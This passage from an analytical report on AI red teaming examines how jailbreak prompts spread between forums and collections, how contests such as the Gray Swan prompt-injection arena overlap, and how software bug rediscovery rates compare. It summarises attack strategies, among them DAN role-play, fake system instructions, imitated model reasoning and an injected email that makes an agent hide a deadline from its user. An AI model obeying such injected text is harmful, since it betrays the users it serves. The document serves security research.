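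The researchers found that most families appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The earliest, a role-play called DAN ("do anything now"), appeared in one section of Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other sections and Discord about a month later. Families usually reached prompt websites last, on average 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord.

One family, which Shen and colleagues named Anarchy, took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people sharing it on Discord had asked others to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection, and the researchers think the delay may have been intentional. This is only one case, and the data would not include any jailbreak that its users kept private for the whole year.

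Public prompts give red teams a common starting set, while private ones reach only the teams with a member in the right group. This affects how much their findings overlap. In the 200-flaw example, two teams share a library that covers 50 flaws, and each finds 82% of those and 10% of the others. Suppose that prompts in a private Discord group would reveal 20 of the other flaws, and that a team with access also finds 82% of those.

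| Who has the private prompts | Flaws both teams find | Estimated remaining | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 35.1 | 12 | 123 |
| Team A only | 36.6 | 18 | 110 |
| Both teams | 48.4 | 10 | 108 |

If both teams have the private prompts, these in effect extend the shared library, and the estimate of remaining flaws falls to 10. Giving the prompts to only one team brings the estimate slightly closer to the truth, but the estimate is far too low in all three cases.

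### Collections that copy one another

Public jailbreaks lasted long enough for several teams to use them. Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. A November 2023 update to ChatGPT reduced the success rate of about 71% of the tested prompts to below 10%, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. After such an update, a team that pastes in the original text and a team that rewords it could report different results from the same public jailbreak.

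The collections also draw on the forums and on each other. Alex Albert started JailbreakChat, one of the websites in the study. According to Fortune (2023), he took jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could submit more and vote on how well each one worked.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later combined archived copies of JailbreakChat with the collection from Shen and colleagues to test programs that detect jailbreaks. They had to remove 50 prompts that Shen and colleagues had taken from JailbreakChat. They also inserted harmful requests into the jailbreaks, some of them from BeaverTails, a dataset that red teamers reuse too. Two teams that choose different collections may therefore still have some of the same prompts.

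Piet and colleagues also checked the labels by hand and with keyword searches. Of 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, only about a third were universal, meaning that a user could combine them with any harmful request. They set aside 1,036 prompts from the website FlowGPT as role-play stories, often long ones meant to draw out explicit content. Shen and colleagues also found that websites supplied over 75% of jailbreaks from September 2023. Part of that shift to websites may have been a fashion for explicit role-play, from which a red team would learn little about new ways past a model's safeguards.

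### Which prompts people choose

When two people use the same collection, the overlap between their attacks depends on how they choose from it. Piet and colleagues had 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat from February to December 2023, with vote counts for 76 jailbreaks, but no record of which ones visitors used. They assumed that novices choose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes (votes for minus votes against), because popular prompts are easy to find. They also assumed that experienced users follow what is trending, and so choose in proportion to how fast a jailbreak's net votes are rising.

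Suppose novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes, and experienced users choose in proportion to how fast the prompts are gaining votes. If a site lists six jailbreaks, one with 500 net votes and the others with 100 each, two novices would choose the same one 30% of the time, compared with 17% if they ignored the votes. If only two of the less popular prompts are gaining votes, both at the same rate, two experienced users would match half the time, but a novice and an experienced user only 10% of the time. If the assumption is right, two testers with similar habits will overlap more than two with different habits, even when all of them use the same site. Nobody appears to have checked the assumption against real choices.

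Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks for each day, on average half by the novice rule and half by the experienced rule. They added about 900 from the other collection, along with harmless prompts from real chats. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, it missed about 0.3% over the whole period. They concluded that universal jailbreaks change slowly.

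If jailbreak prompts change slowly, teams working months apart would still use related attacks. But the sampling makes the prompts more likely to appear to change slowly, because votes accumulate and simulated novices keep choosing older, popular prompts. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, later changes in the JailbreakChat sample, which supplied about three quarters of the jailbreaks in the dataset, mostly reflect votes on prompts that were already there.

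### Tactics outside the lists

Many people who jailbreak chatbots never post their prompts anywhere. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which introduced the automated method WildTeaming, looked for their tactics in LMSYS-1M and WildChat, two public records of conversations with chatbot users who had not been asked to break anything. The researchers kept 16,854 prompts that looked like attacks and had GPT-4 list the tactics in each one. They then grouped the resulting 105,438 uses of tactics into 5,688 clusters with similar descriptions.

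The same procedure found 510 clusters in DAN, a collection of 666 shared jailbreaks named after the role-play. It found between 118 and 162 clusters for each of three automated attack methods, with about 400 prompts per method. The range of tactics in use is therefore much wider than any one of these lists covers.

The size of the gap is harder to judge. The conversations supplied 25 times as many prompts as the DAN collection but only 11 times as many clusters. New tactics become rarer as a sample grows, so a fair comparison would take 666 random prompts from the conversations and count their clusters. By that measure, the DAN collection might be as varied as the conversations.

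The overlap between the two sets of conversations can also be used to estimate the total number of clusters. LMSYS-1M had 2,526 clusters and WildChat had 3,903, a sum of 6,429. The combined total was 5,688, so about 741 clusters must have appeared in both. The Lincoln–Petersen formula then gives a total of 2,526 × 3,903 / 741, or about 13,300 clusters, more than twice the 5,688 found.

This estimate is rough. Sorting the two sets together may have grouped tactics differently from sorting them separately. The estimate would also be too high if GPT-4 described some tactics in two ways, and too low if users of both chatbots copied tactics from the same forums. Several tactics may also exploit the same weakness in a model, so each cluster of tactics does not necessarily represent a separate flaw.

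### Since 2023

No later study appears to have followed individual jailbreaks from platform to platform. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues built a system that could do so (*PrompTrend*, 2025), but their results are a snapshot from January to May 2025, and their diagrams of how prompts spread are only illustrations. The system searched Reddit, Discord, X, GitHub and security forums and found 312 usable prompts. Only 198 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates, so more than a third resembled another prompt in the set.

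Of the 198, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums, so Discord and Reddit were still major sources two years after the first study. Gasmi and colleagues did not search prompt websites, so we can't tell from their figures whether those sites still supply most jailbreaks. They also left out private channels and languages other than English.

The types of attack differed by platform. About half of the Discord prompts relied on psychological manipulation, and two thirds of the GitHub prompts were technical. A team that follows Discord may therefore start with quite different material from one that follows GitHub, although both use public sources.

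Public prompts also seem to work less well than they used to. Shen and colleagues found that the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time on four other models. Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewrites on nine commercial models, and about 2% of attempts succeeded. Only 12 of the 71 rewriting methods worked more than 2% of the time on more than one model family.

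The two studies don't show the exact size of the decline, because one reports results for the best prompts and the other averages over many rewritings, some of which may have spoiled a working prompt. The 2025 paper is also internally inconsistent, since it describes a filter that passes 2,800 unique vulnerabilities from each day's posts, yet the whole study started with 352 candidates. If public prompts do now fail more often, a shared collection will add fewer findings to each team's list and account for less of the overlap.

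The places where people share jailbreaks have changed too. Reddit's main jailbreaking section grew from about 13,500 users when Shen and colleagues studied it to over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. Users moved to Discord and decentralised platforms, and X announced terms that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper relaying a WIRED report, describes what was probably the same ban and reports that the section had become a place to trade prompts for making Google's Gemini undress women in photographs.

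Large groups still exist. To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on the Guardian, describes one run from San José, California, in which nearly 9,000 jailbreakers share and discuss techniques. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports research by Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, which found that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord, promote them on X and sell them on Telegram. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, said his view of X as a gateway to other platforms was partly a subjective interpretation.

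The pattern from 2023, in which people develop jailbreaks in chat groups and others pick them up elsewhere, still seems to hold. The 23-day delay was measured in a single year, and there is no good reason to apply it to 2026. With Reddit's largest jailbreak section gone, a new jailbreak may take longer to reach someone outside the right Discord group, which would make the common starting set smaller and access to it less equal.

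### From users to professional red teams

These records show copying among people who post jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues considered the accounts that posted only once to be mostly amateurs. None of the datasets contains logs from a company's red team. Professionals might copy public prompts to save time, which would increase the overlap between their findings, or avoid them because the developer has probably already fixed the flaws they reveal, which would reduce it.

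Public jailbreaking techniques can reach red teams through staff and automated tools. To Vima describes Valen Tagliabue, who won a public jailbreaking competition and then spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to explore the limits of its Claude models. He could have brought public techniques to that work, but the newspaper doesn't report that he did. Automated tools are a more direct route. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* notes that the attack method AutoDAN evolves new jailbreaks from ones that people wrote. A red team that runs such a tool starts from other people's prompts even if nobody on the team has visited a forum.

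One dataset comes closer to organised red teaming because it includes conversations from red-teaming events at DEF CON in 2023 and 2024. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered its 2.2 million conversations for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, and compared about 104,000 of them on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how much the text could be compressed. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Differences between groups of users were mostly negligible or small, and the largest were between the two DEF CON events.

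This does not prove that red teamers and ordinary users attack alike, because two prompts can be equally long and equally varied but exploit different flaws. Creo and colleagues also counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when a program rated both the user and the chatbot as toxic. That test includes users who were merely abusive and misses polite requests that produced dangerous instructions in neutral language.

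A developer could test the connection by splitting its teams' findings, as it would for a shared library, by whether any jailbreak that was public before the campaign reveals them. Teams A and B from the earlier example found 60 and 50 flaws, 30 of them shared. Suppose public prompts reveal 24 of the 30 shared flaws, five of the 30 that only A found, and five of the 20 that only B found. Separate estimates then give 29 × 29 / 24, or about 35, flaws that public prompts can reveal and 31 × 21 / 6, or about 109, that they can't. The estimated number still to be found rises from 20 to about 64, nearly all of which public prompts can't reveal. If public prompts instead revealed about the same proportion of shared and unshared flaws, the overlap would need another explanation.

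## Shared platforms, testers and tools in organised red teaming

It is hard to tell how much professional red teams take from public forums, but easier to see how their evaluations are linked. Developers often sponsor the same competitions and hire the same firms. The best-documented case is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest in which people hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week round with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

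### One contest for several developers

The security company Gray Swan ran the contest on its own platform. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic proposed the contest, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and both institutes commented on the scenarios and scoring. Results for Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models therefore came from the same tasks and scoring rules, and often from the same people.

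In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the assistant's reply did not reveal what had happened. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as upper limits for this kind of attack. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

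The 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. Most models drew between 130 and 160 people each, so the average participant attacked about four models. Dziemian and colleagues warn that people could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. The organisers did hide the models' names and shuffle their order for each participant, so a shared belief about which company's model was weakest could not steer everyone to the same one.

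Regular testers who return for a second round can make a search look almost complete. Suppose their usual techniques reveal 88 flaws in a model and they find all 88 in both rounds. Occasional participants, different people each time, find 12 other flaws per round, with one in common. Each round then produces 100 flaws, 89 of them shared, so the overlap estimate is 112 flaws in total, and the two rounds have found 111. For the flaws outside the regulars' techniques, the estimate is 12 × 12 / 1, or 144, and the rounds have found only 23. An overlap of one makes that estimate very rough, and the correction for small numbers reduces it to about 84, but that still leaves about 60 flaws unfound instead of one.

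### Successes that never level off

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This could mean that the models have an enormous number of flaws, but it could also result from how the organisers counted successes. They removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model in the same scenario, so an attack with one changed word counted as a new success. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have sent many attempts using one strategy, and say they did not know the right way to remove such duplicates. For several models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

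Whether a search for flaws is complete depends on how a flaw is defined. Participants made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and succeeded about 1,700 times, breaking it in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. That search was complete if each scenario counts as one flaw, but had hardly begun if each different attack text does. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 roughly 60 times, in 13 of the 37 scenarios, so the search for its flaws was incomplete by either definition.

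The organisers also reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed the second time, even on the model where they had first worked. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. This randomness lowers the duplicate rate between two teams without correcting the estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose two teams run the same 60 prompts, each of which reveals a different flaw half the time. Each team will find about 30 flaws, and they will share about 15. The duplicate rate is only 50%, but the estimate is 30 × 30 / 15, or 60, which covers only the flaws those prompts can reveal.

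### One person's template

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. About half of all attempts claimed a valid reason for the harmful action, and 44% told the agent to carry out the action without mentioning it. Strategies this broad will appear in almost any two red teams' reports, so this overlap is weak evidence that the teams found the same flaws.

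A second analysis compared the texts themselves. It looked for groups of successful attacks that were nearly identical and worked in at least three scenarios, and found five:

| Kind of template | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world with a control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Official-looking document that replaces the rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
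| Formatted list of priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Invented settings for the model's ethics | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

In the abstract, Dziemian and colleagues describe universal strategies that work across 21 of the 41 scenarios, but only one template did so, and one person wrote all 63 of its attacks. They suggest that participants may have converged on similar templates because they knew the same techniques. This could explain the last row, which had nine contributors, but not the other four, which show how widely one person can apply an idea. If two red teams had the first template, they could report the same failure in up to 21 scenarios, and a reader might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

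The reruns also tested each attack on every other model. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that anyone can download and run, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit deeper weaknesses that many models share. But participants may also have developed their attacks on weaker models before trying them on Opus, which would also explain why those attacks worked on the weaker models. Records of the order in which each person attacked the models could show which explanation is better.

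### Where the attacks go afterwards

Gray Swan gave each partner developer the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. Of the 2,679 attacks in the sample, 957 had beaten one of the four open-weight models, so every partner can use more than a third of the sample. The attacks on Qwen3 VL, at least, would add little overlap to the partners' findings on the strongest models, since they hardly ever worked on those models. The British and American institutes received the complete data. If both use it when they test a new model, they will start from the same attacks, including those that beat the most resistant models.

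The contest also drew on an earlier agent competition, which Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Nine of the paper's 15 authors also worked on the later paper, and Dziemian and colleagues say that lessons from earlier competitions informed the pass mark for their judge.

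Techniques lasted from one contest to the next. Zou and colleagues list imitating the model's own reasoning and posing as new system instructions among the most common successful strategies in the 2025 contest. In the later contest, imitated reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies, at 4.3%, and participants used fake system instructions in about 82,000 attempts. The 2025 contest also produced attacks that could be reused with almost no changes. One template, with a new request swapped in, broke three of Google's Gemini models in 45% to 58% of the scenarios. There appears to be no published count of how many people entered both contests, so the techniques may have lasted because the same participants returned, because newcomers learned them, or because they are obvious to anyone who attacks an agent.

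Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the contest every quarter. The AI developer Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026 with its first open-weight model. According to the report, Gray Swan held a round in the last quarter of 2025 and five more between then and August 2026. Reflection names Google DeepMind as a partner alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and used the Arena to test Beam. Reflection and other leading developers were also sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty on indirect prompt injection.

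### From contestants to an automated attacker

Reflection also paid Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Gray Swan trains Shade partly on techniques from its public contests, so if Shade and the Arena contestants broke a developer's model in the same ways, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

Anthropic also used Shade, in evaluations for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Dziemian and colleagues, and Reflection used it a year later. Gray Swan had trained Shade's attacker, which writes hidden instructions, against Claude models, and Reflection warns that comparisons between models therefore need caution. The attacker may be less effective on models whose weaknesses differ from Claude's. If so, two developers could both get reassuring results from Shade for that reason, rather than because their models have few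 flaws.

### What the prizes reward

Prize rules can encourage or discourage copying. The 2025 agent competition had a $171,800 prize pool that rewarded, among other things, the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Rewarding total successes encourages people to reuse a working template against as many scenarios and models as they can, and rewarding speed favours people who start with techniques they already know. Both rules tend to make participants' findings overlap. First-break prizes encourage people to look for something nobody has reported, and to keep a discovery secret until they have claimed the prize.

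If a contest pays only the first person to report each flaw, as many software bounties do, later finders have little reason to report it. This hides overlap and makes the estimate of undiscovered flaws too high. A contest could instead let someone take a prize by shortening the current winner's prompt. Contestants would then do best to start by copying that prompt, and the final prompts would be so similar that counting them would reveal almost nothing about the number of flaws.

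*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty that Anthropic ran to test its jailbreak detectors. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne and estimates that 183 actively took part. It gave everyone the same ten forbidden questions and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. Participants therefore had a reason to adapt one approach to all ten. They tried well-known jailbreaks, including the DAN role-play, but none of the 113 reports succeeded on every question.

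Most of the best reports used one of two strategies. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it looked innocent. Others got the model to write answers so long that they scored points in the automated marking, even though much of the text was irrelevant. The researchers concluded that these participants had mainly exploited the marking rather than the detectors. Participants had the same questions, system description and kind of feedback on which answers passed, so it is unsurprising that several found the same weakness. An overlap estimate based on these reports would largely measure how thoroughly people had explored the marking scheme.

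The ten questions also varied greatly in difficulty. Only four reports answered the hardest, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Four reports form six pairs and more than 30 form at least 465, so two reports chosen at random were over 70 times as likely to have both answered the easiest question as the hardest. Easy questions alone would therefore produce much of the overlap between participants.

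### Open-source tools and public test sets

Any team can download attack tools for free. Microsoft's PyRIT is a framework for systematically generating attack prompts. NVIDIA maintains garak, which scans a model with stored attacks, including versions of DAN, and checks the replies. Two teams that run garak with the same settings will send largely the same prompts. Teams that build their own attacks with PyRIT can vary them more, but they may load the same public prompts.

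Nobody appears to have measured how many red teams use either tool. The nearest evidence concerns automation in general. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users between February 2024 and March 2025 on Crucible, a platform where people try to extract protected information from language models or otherwise make them break their instructions. They classified only about 4% of sessions as automated. Similarly, most of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed did not rely on automated tools.

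Few users automated their attacks, but those who did solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they automated at least some attempts, compared with 47.6% for manual attempts. People who write attack programs may also be more skilled or more persistent, which may explain part of the difference. Automated attacks did best on challenges that reward systematic searching, while people working by hand were faster on some that need creative reasoning. Like the code readers and testers in the railway signalling experiment, a manual team and an automated team may therefore find more flaws between them than two teams of the same kind.

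Crucible is a shared source because it offers users example code for sending attacks automatically and has hosted official competitions, including one at the Black Hat security conference. As with the Arena, a large share of its attempts came from a few people. Half of its users made 18 attempts or fewer, but one made 37,698, or 18% of the total.

Developers who exchange nothing can still get matching results by using the same public test set. Reflection tested Beam and ten other models with tasks based on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, and used its default attack, a fixed message that poses as the user. The attack succeeded 3.1% of the time on Beam and never on two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Other developers who run the same attack may get similarly low figures, but Reflection says that its results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. When Shade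 adapted its attacks to Beam, individual attempts rarely worked, but it eventually succeeded in most of its prompt-injection scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues point out that defences that had blocked every known attack have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### The same outside testers

No one seems to have published a count of how often the same outside testers appear in different developers' 2025 and 2026 system cards, the documents that describe a model's pre-release tests. The examples above show that some overlap exists, since Gray Swan has worked for both Anthropic and Reflection. They can't show how common it is, because a search that starts with Gray Swan's contests will naturally find Gray Swan's customers.

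Reflection's Beam report describes six kinds of outside testing. Gray Swan carried out four of them: the Shade attacks, the Arena, the bounty and a test of whether the model cheats on its tasks. Because one company ran all four, they are not independent confirmations of Beam's safety.

In the other two kinds, the outside testers had also supplied material for Reflection's own tests. Irregular, a security company, tested Beam's ability to carry out cyberattacks and judged that it did not materially change the threat. Reflection had reached a similar conclusion from an internal test and says the two results agree. But Irregular had also written challenges for that internal test. In both tests, Beam did reasonably well on short tasks and poorly on a set of long, multi-stage challenges that Irregular calls CyScenarioBench. The shared conclusion may be correct, but if Irregular's challenges leave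 out some kind of attack, both tests probably missed it.

Handshake and Mercor, which supply people to write and check material for AI developers, both wrote conversations for Reflection's safety test. Their testers then attacked Beam, for 1,000 hours at Handshake and 500 at Mercor. They covered the same 13 categories of harm. Reflection does not say whether the people who wrote the conversations also did the red teaming. If they did, both exercises would reflect the same people's ideas of what a harmful request looks like.

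Reflection also trained Beam on failures from earlier rounds of this red teaming. That training would have reduced the overlap between Handshake's findings and Mercor's, while the shared list of categories would have increased it. The report gives the hours each company worked but not the findings they had in common, so outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger.

Hiring the same testers makes sense because few organisations have the skill to attack a leading model, and testers who have worked on several can compare them. Using one platform also puts every model through the same scenarios. But several reports that look like separate evidence may then depend on the judgement of one company and a few dozen regular contestants.

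### Identical training, different jailbreaks

The same techniques may not produce the same findings on different models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether the same jailbreaks would work on two models that had learned from the same text and received the same safety training. They started with 75 models that other researchers had trained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection differed only in the random numbers that set the model's starting state and the order of the text. They then put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

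They tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each model and measured how often it succeeded. They then compared pairs of models by the correlation between these success rates, which is 1 if the same prompts work equally well on both.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same first training run, with safety examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same text, but separate first training runs | 0.811 |
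| Neither the same text nor the same first training run | 0.779 |

Most of the drop came from repeating the first training run, and changing the text as well made little difference. One group of 1,212 prompts combined harmful requests with 91 attack templates. The same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a first run.

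Two red teams can run the same library against two similar models and reach different conclusions about which attacks matter. If their lists differ, that does not show that the teams searched differently. A list of flaws from one model also does not help to estimate how many remain in another.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from a separate run, so a good library would remain useful on both. Their largest models had one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while Beam has about 500 billion, and they did not test whether separate runs of a model that large would differ as much. In Gray Swan's contests, some attacks worked on leading models from several companies, which suggests that strong templates can work despite much larger differences in training.

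A developer that splits its model's flaws by whether a shared library covers them should therefore run the library again after training a new model from scratch, even on the same text, before applying an old estimate to that model. If the developer only repeats the safety training, the set of covered flaws will probably change little.

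## Duplicate reports among software bug hunters

Companies that test AI models rarely publish who found which flaw and when, but many software projects keep a public tracker that shows who reported each security bug, on what date, and whether someone else had already reported it. These records are the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens when many people search one target with the same tools.

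### The Linux security list

Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, receive reports of serious security bugs on a private mailing list. In March 2026, the veteran maintainer Willy Tarreau said that every day two people using possibly slightly different tools now reported the same bug, which had never happened before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Willison (2026) reposted his comments. Tarreau said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, and worthless AI-generated reports made up the increase. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct.

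In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, said the list had become almost unmanageable. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes him blaming "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or telling people that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

The Linux kernel project has since revised its guidance. Its documentation page *Security bugs* says that bugs people find with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Anyone who finds a bug with AI must therefore treat it as public under the guidance, but should share the code that triggers it only if a maintainer asks. Torvalds thinks secrecy makes the duplication worse. People who write to a private list can't see that someone else has already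 reported the bug.

According to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, the Linux maintainers reasoned that secrecy has little benefit if several researchers can find the same bug with common tools. Attackers can use those tools too. The maintainers did not take the duplicates as a sign that few bugs were left.

There appears to be no published count of the duplicates. The documentation says only that a "significant part" of reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed, and discussions on the private list are to stay confidential for ever. The evidence from the Linux case is therefore testimony from people who read the reports, but it can't show how much of the duplication the tools caused.

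Higher report volume alone could have caused much of the rise in duplicates. Suppose hunters can find 1,000 bugs in the kernel, all equally easy to find, and each stays open for two weeks after the first report. At 2.5 reports a week, about five bugs are open at any time, so a new report has a 0.5% chance of repeating one of them, and maintainers see a duplicate about once every 80 weeks. At seven reports a day, about 100 bugs are open, the chance is 10%, and maintainers see about five duplicates a week. Duplicates go from almost unheard of to nearly daily, much as Tarreau described, even though no hunters in this example share tools.

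However, volume is a poor explanation for the same-day reports. In the example, only about 3% of duplicates would arrive on the same day as the first report. If same-day duplicates are common, as the documentation claims, something probably prompted several people to look at the same code at once, such as a new tool or a bug that had just been in the news.

Shared tools may become more common. Aggarwal and Singh describe a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair bugs automatically. In the final, the systems found 86% of the bugs planted by the organisers, up from 37% for the best systems in the semi-final a year earlier. All seven finalists' systems became open source. Since the organisers know which planted bugs each system missed, comparing the seven lists would directly measure how much the systems tend to miss the same bugs.

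### Three earlier measurements

Security researchers call it rediscovery when a second party finds a vulnerability that someone already knows about. They have mostly studied it to decide whether a government or company can safely keep a vulnerability secret, rather than to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) responded to Eric Rescorla's argument that software contains so many vulnerabilities that two people will rarely find the same one. Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities. For 14 of these (7.7%), Microsoft credited two or three parties, and at least one had confirmed, in a published report or by email, that the discoveries were independent. Ozment thought 14 was an undercount,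 partly because Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter.

The likely causes Ozment listed include hunters using similar tools, small areas of critical code that everyone searches, and new types of vulnerability that send everyone looking for more examples. He concluded that such causes bias the search heavily, although he thought it was probably still random at its core. In a later paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, he criticised the assumption in models of the process that discoveries are independent.

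Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used 2,679 vulnerability records in *Taking Stock*, drawn from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, Google's Android operating system, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. They included only vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, one of which could be the developer's own staff. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

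Google's ClusterFuzz system feeds junk data to Chrome until something crashes, then files its own bug reports. An early version of the study by Herr and colleagues counted some cases in which ClusterFuzz, or one person, reported the same bug twice. Removing these helped to lower their duplicate rate for Chrome by about three percentage points. They kept cases in which ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same bug, and said that two hunters using the same open-source tool would also count, because attackers are likely to use a widely available tool as well. This makes sense for judging whether a secret bug will stay secret, but the same matches are misleading for estimating how many bugs nobody has found, because they come from the part of the program that the tool searches well.

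Herr and colleagues also doubted that the remaining matches were fully independent. Two well-known researchers had published a run of bugs in Microsoft's malware scanner, so anyone following their work would have known the scanner was a good place to look.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. The data came from a private group and covered 2002 to 2016. The group had kept its vulnerabilities secret, so Ablon and Bogart could check how many of them other people later found and made public. Over the 14 years, it was about 40%. They also estimated an annual rate by assuming that the owner of such a stockpile discards publicly known vulnerabilities once a year. In the median year, the owner would discard 5.76%. With a check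 every 90 days, the median was 0.87% per check.

| Study | Vulnerabilities | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft bulletins | Two or more outside reporters before the fix | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four products | Reports from two parties, one of which may be the developer | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 in a private stockpile | Public discovery of a secret vulnerability | 5.76% a year |

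### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference comes from who could count as the second finder. Ozment counted a bug only if two outsiders had found it, which left out bugs found by one outsider and Microsoft's own staff. Herr and colleagues could count those. Ablon and Bogart compared one group's stockpile with the vulnerabilities others had published, so their rate leaves out anyone who found the same vulnerability and kept quiet. Hanno Böck objected on his blog that nobody could know how much of the stockpile outsiders had found without seeing every other secret collection. He is right, so the 5.76% is best read as a minimum.

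The time other people have to find the same bug also differs. In the first two studies, that time largely ended when the developer published a fix. Ozment thought Microsoft usually took less than three months, but for half of his 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities, more than three months passed between the first report and publication, and for three of them, more than a year.

Time doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Three months after the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with less than 1% of the RAND stockpile. Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to data and method, and point out that RAND's sample was meant to resemble what a government might hold. A government's collection contains bugs it could exploit in an operation, while developers' trackers contain whatever people report. However,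 Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried vulnerabilities could overlap heavily if researchers use the same techniques.

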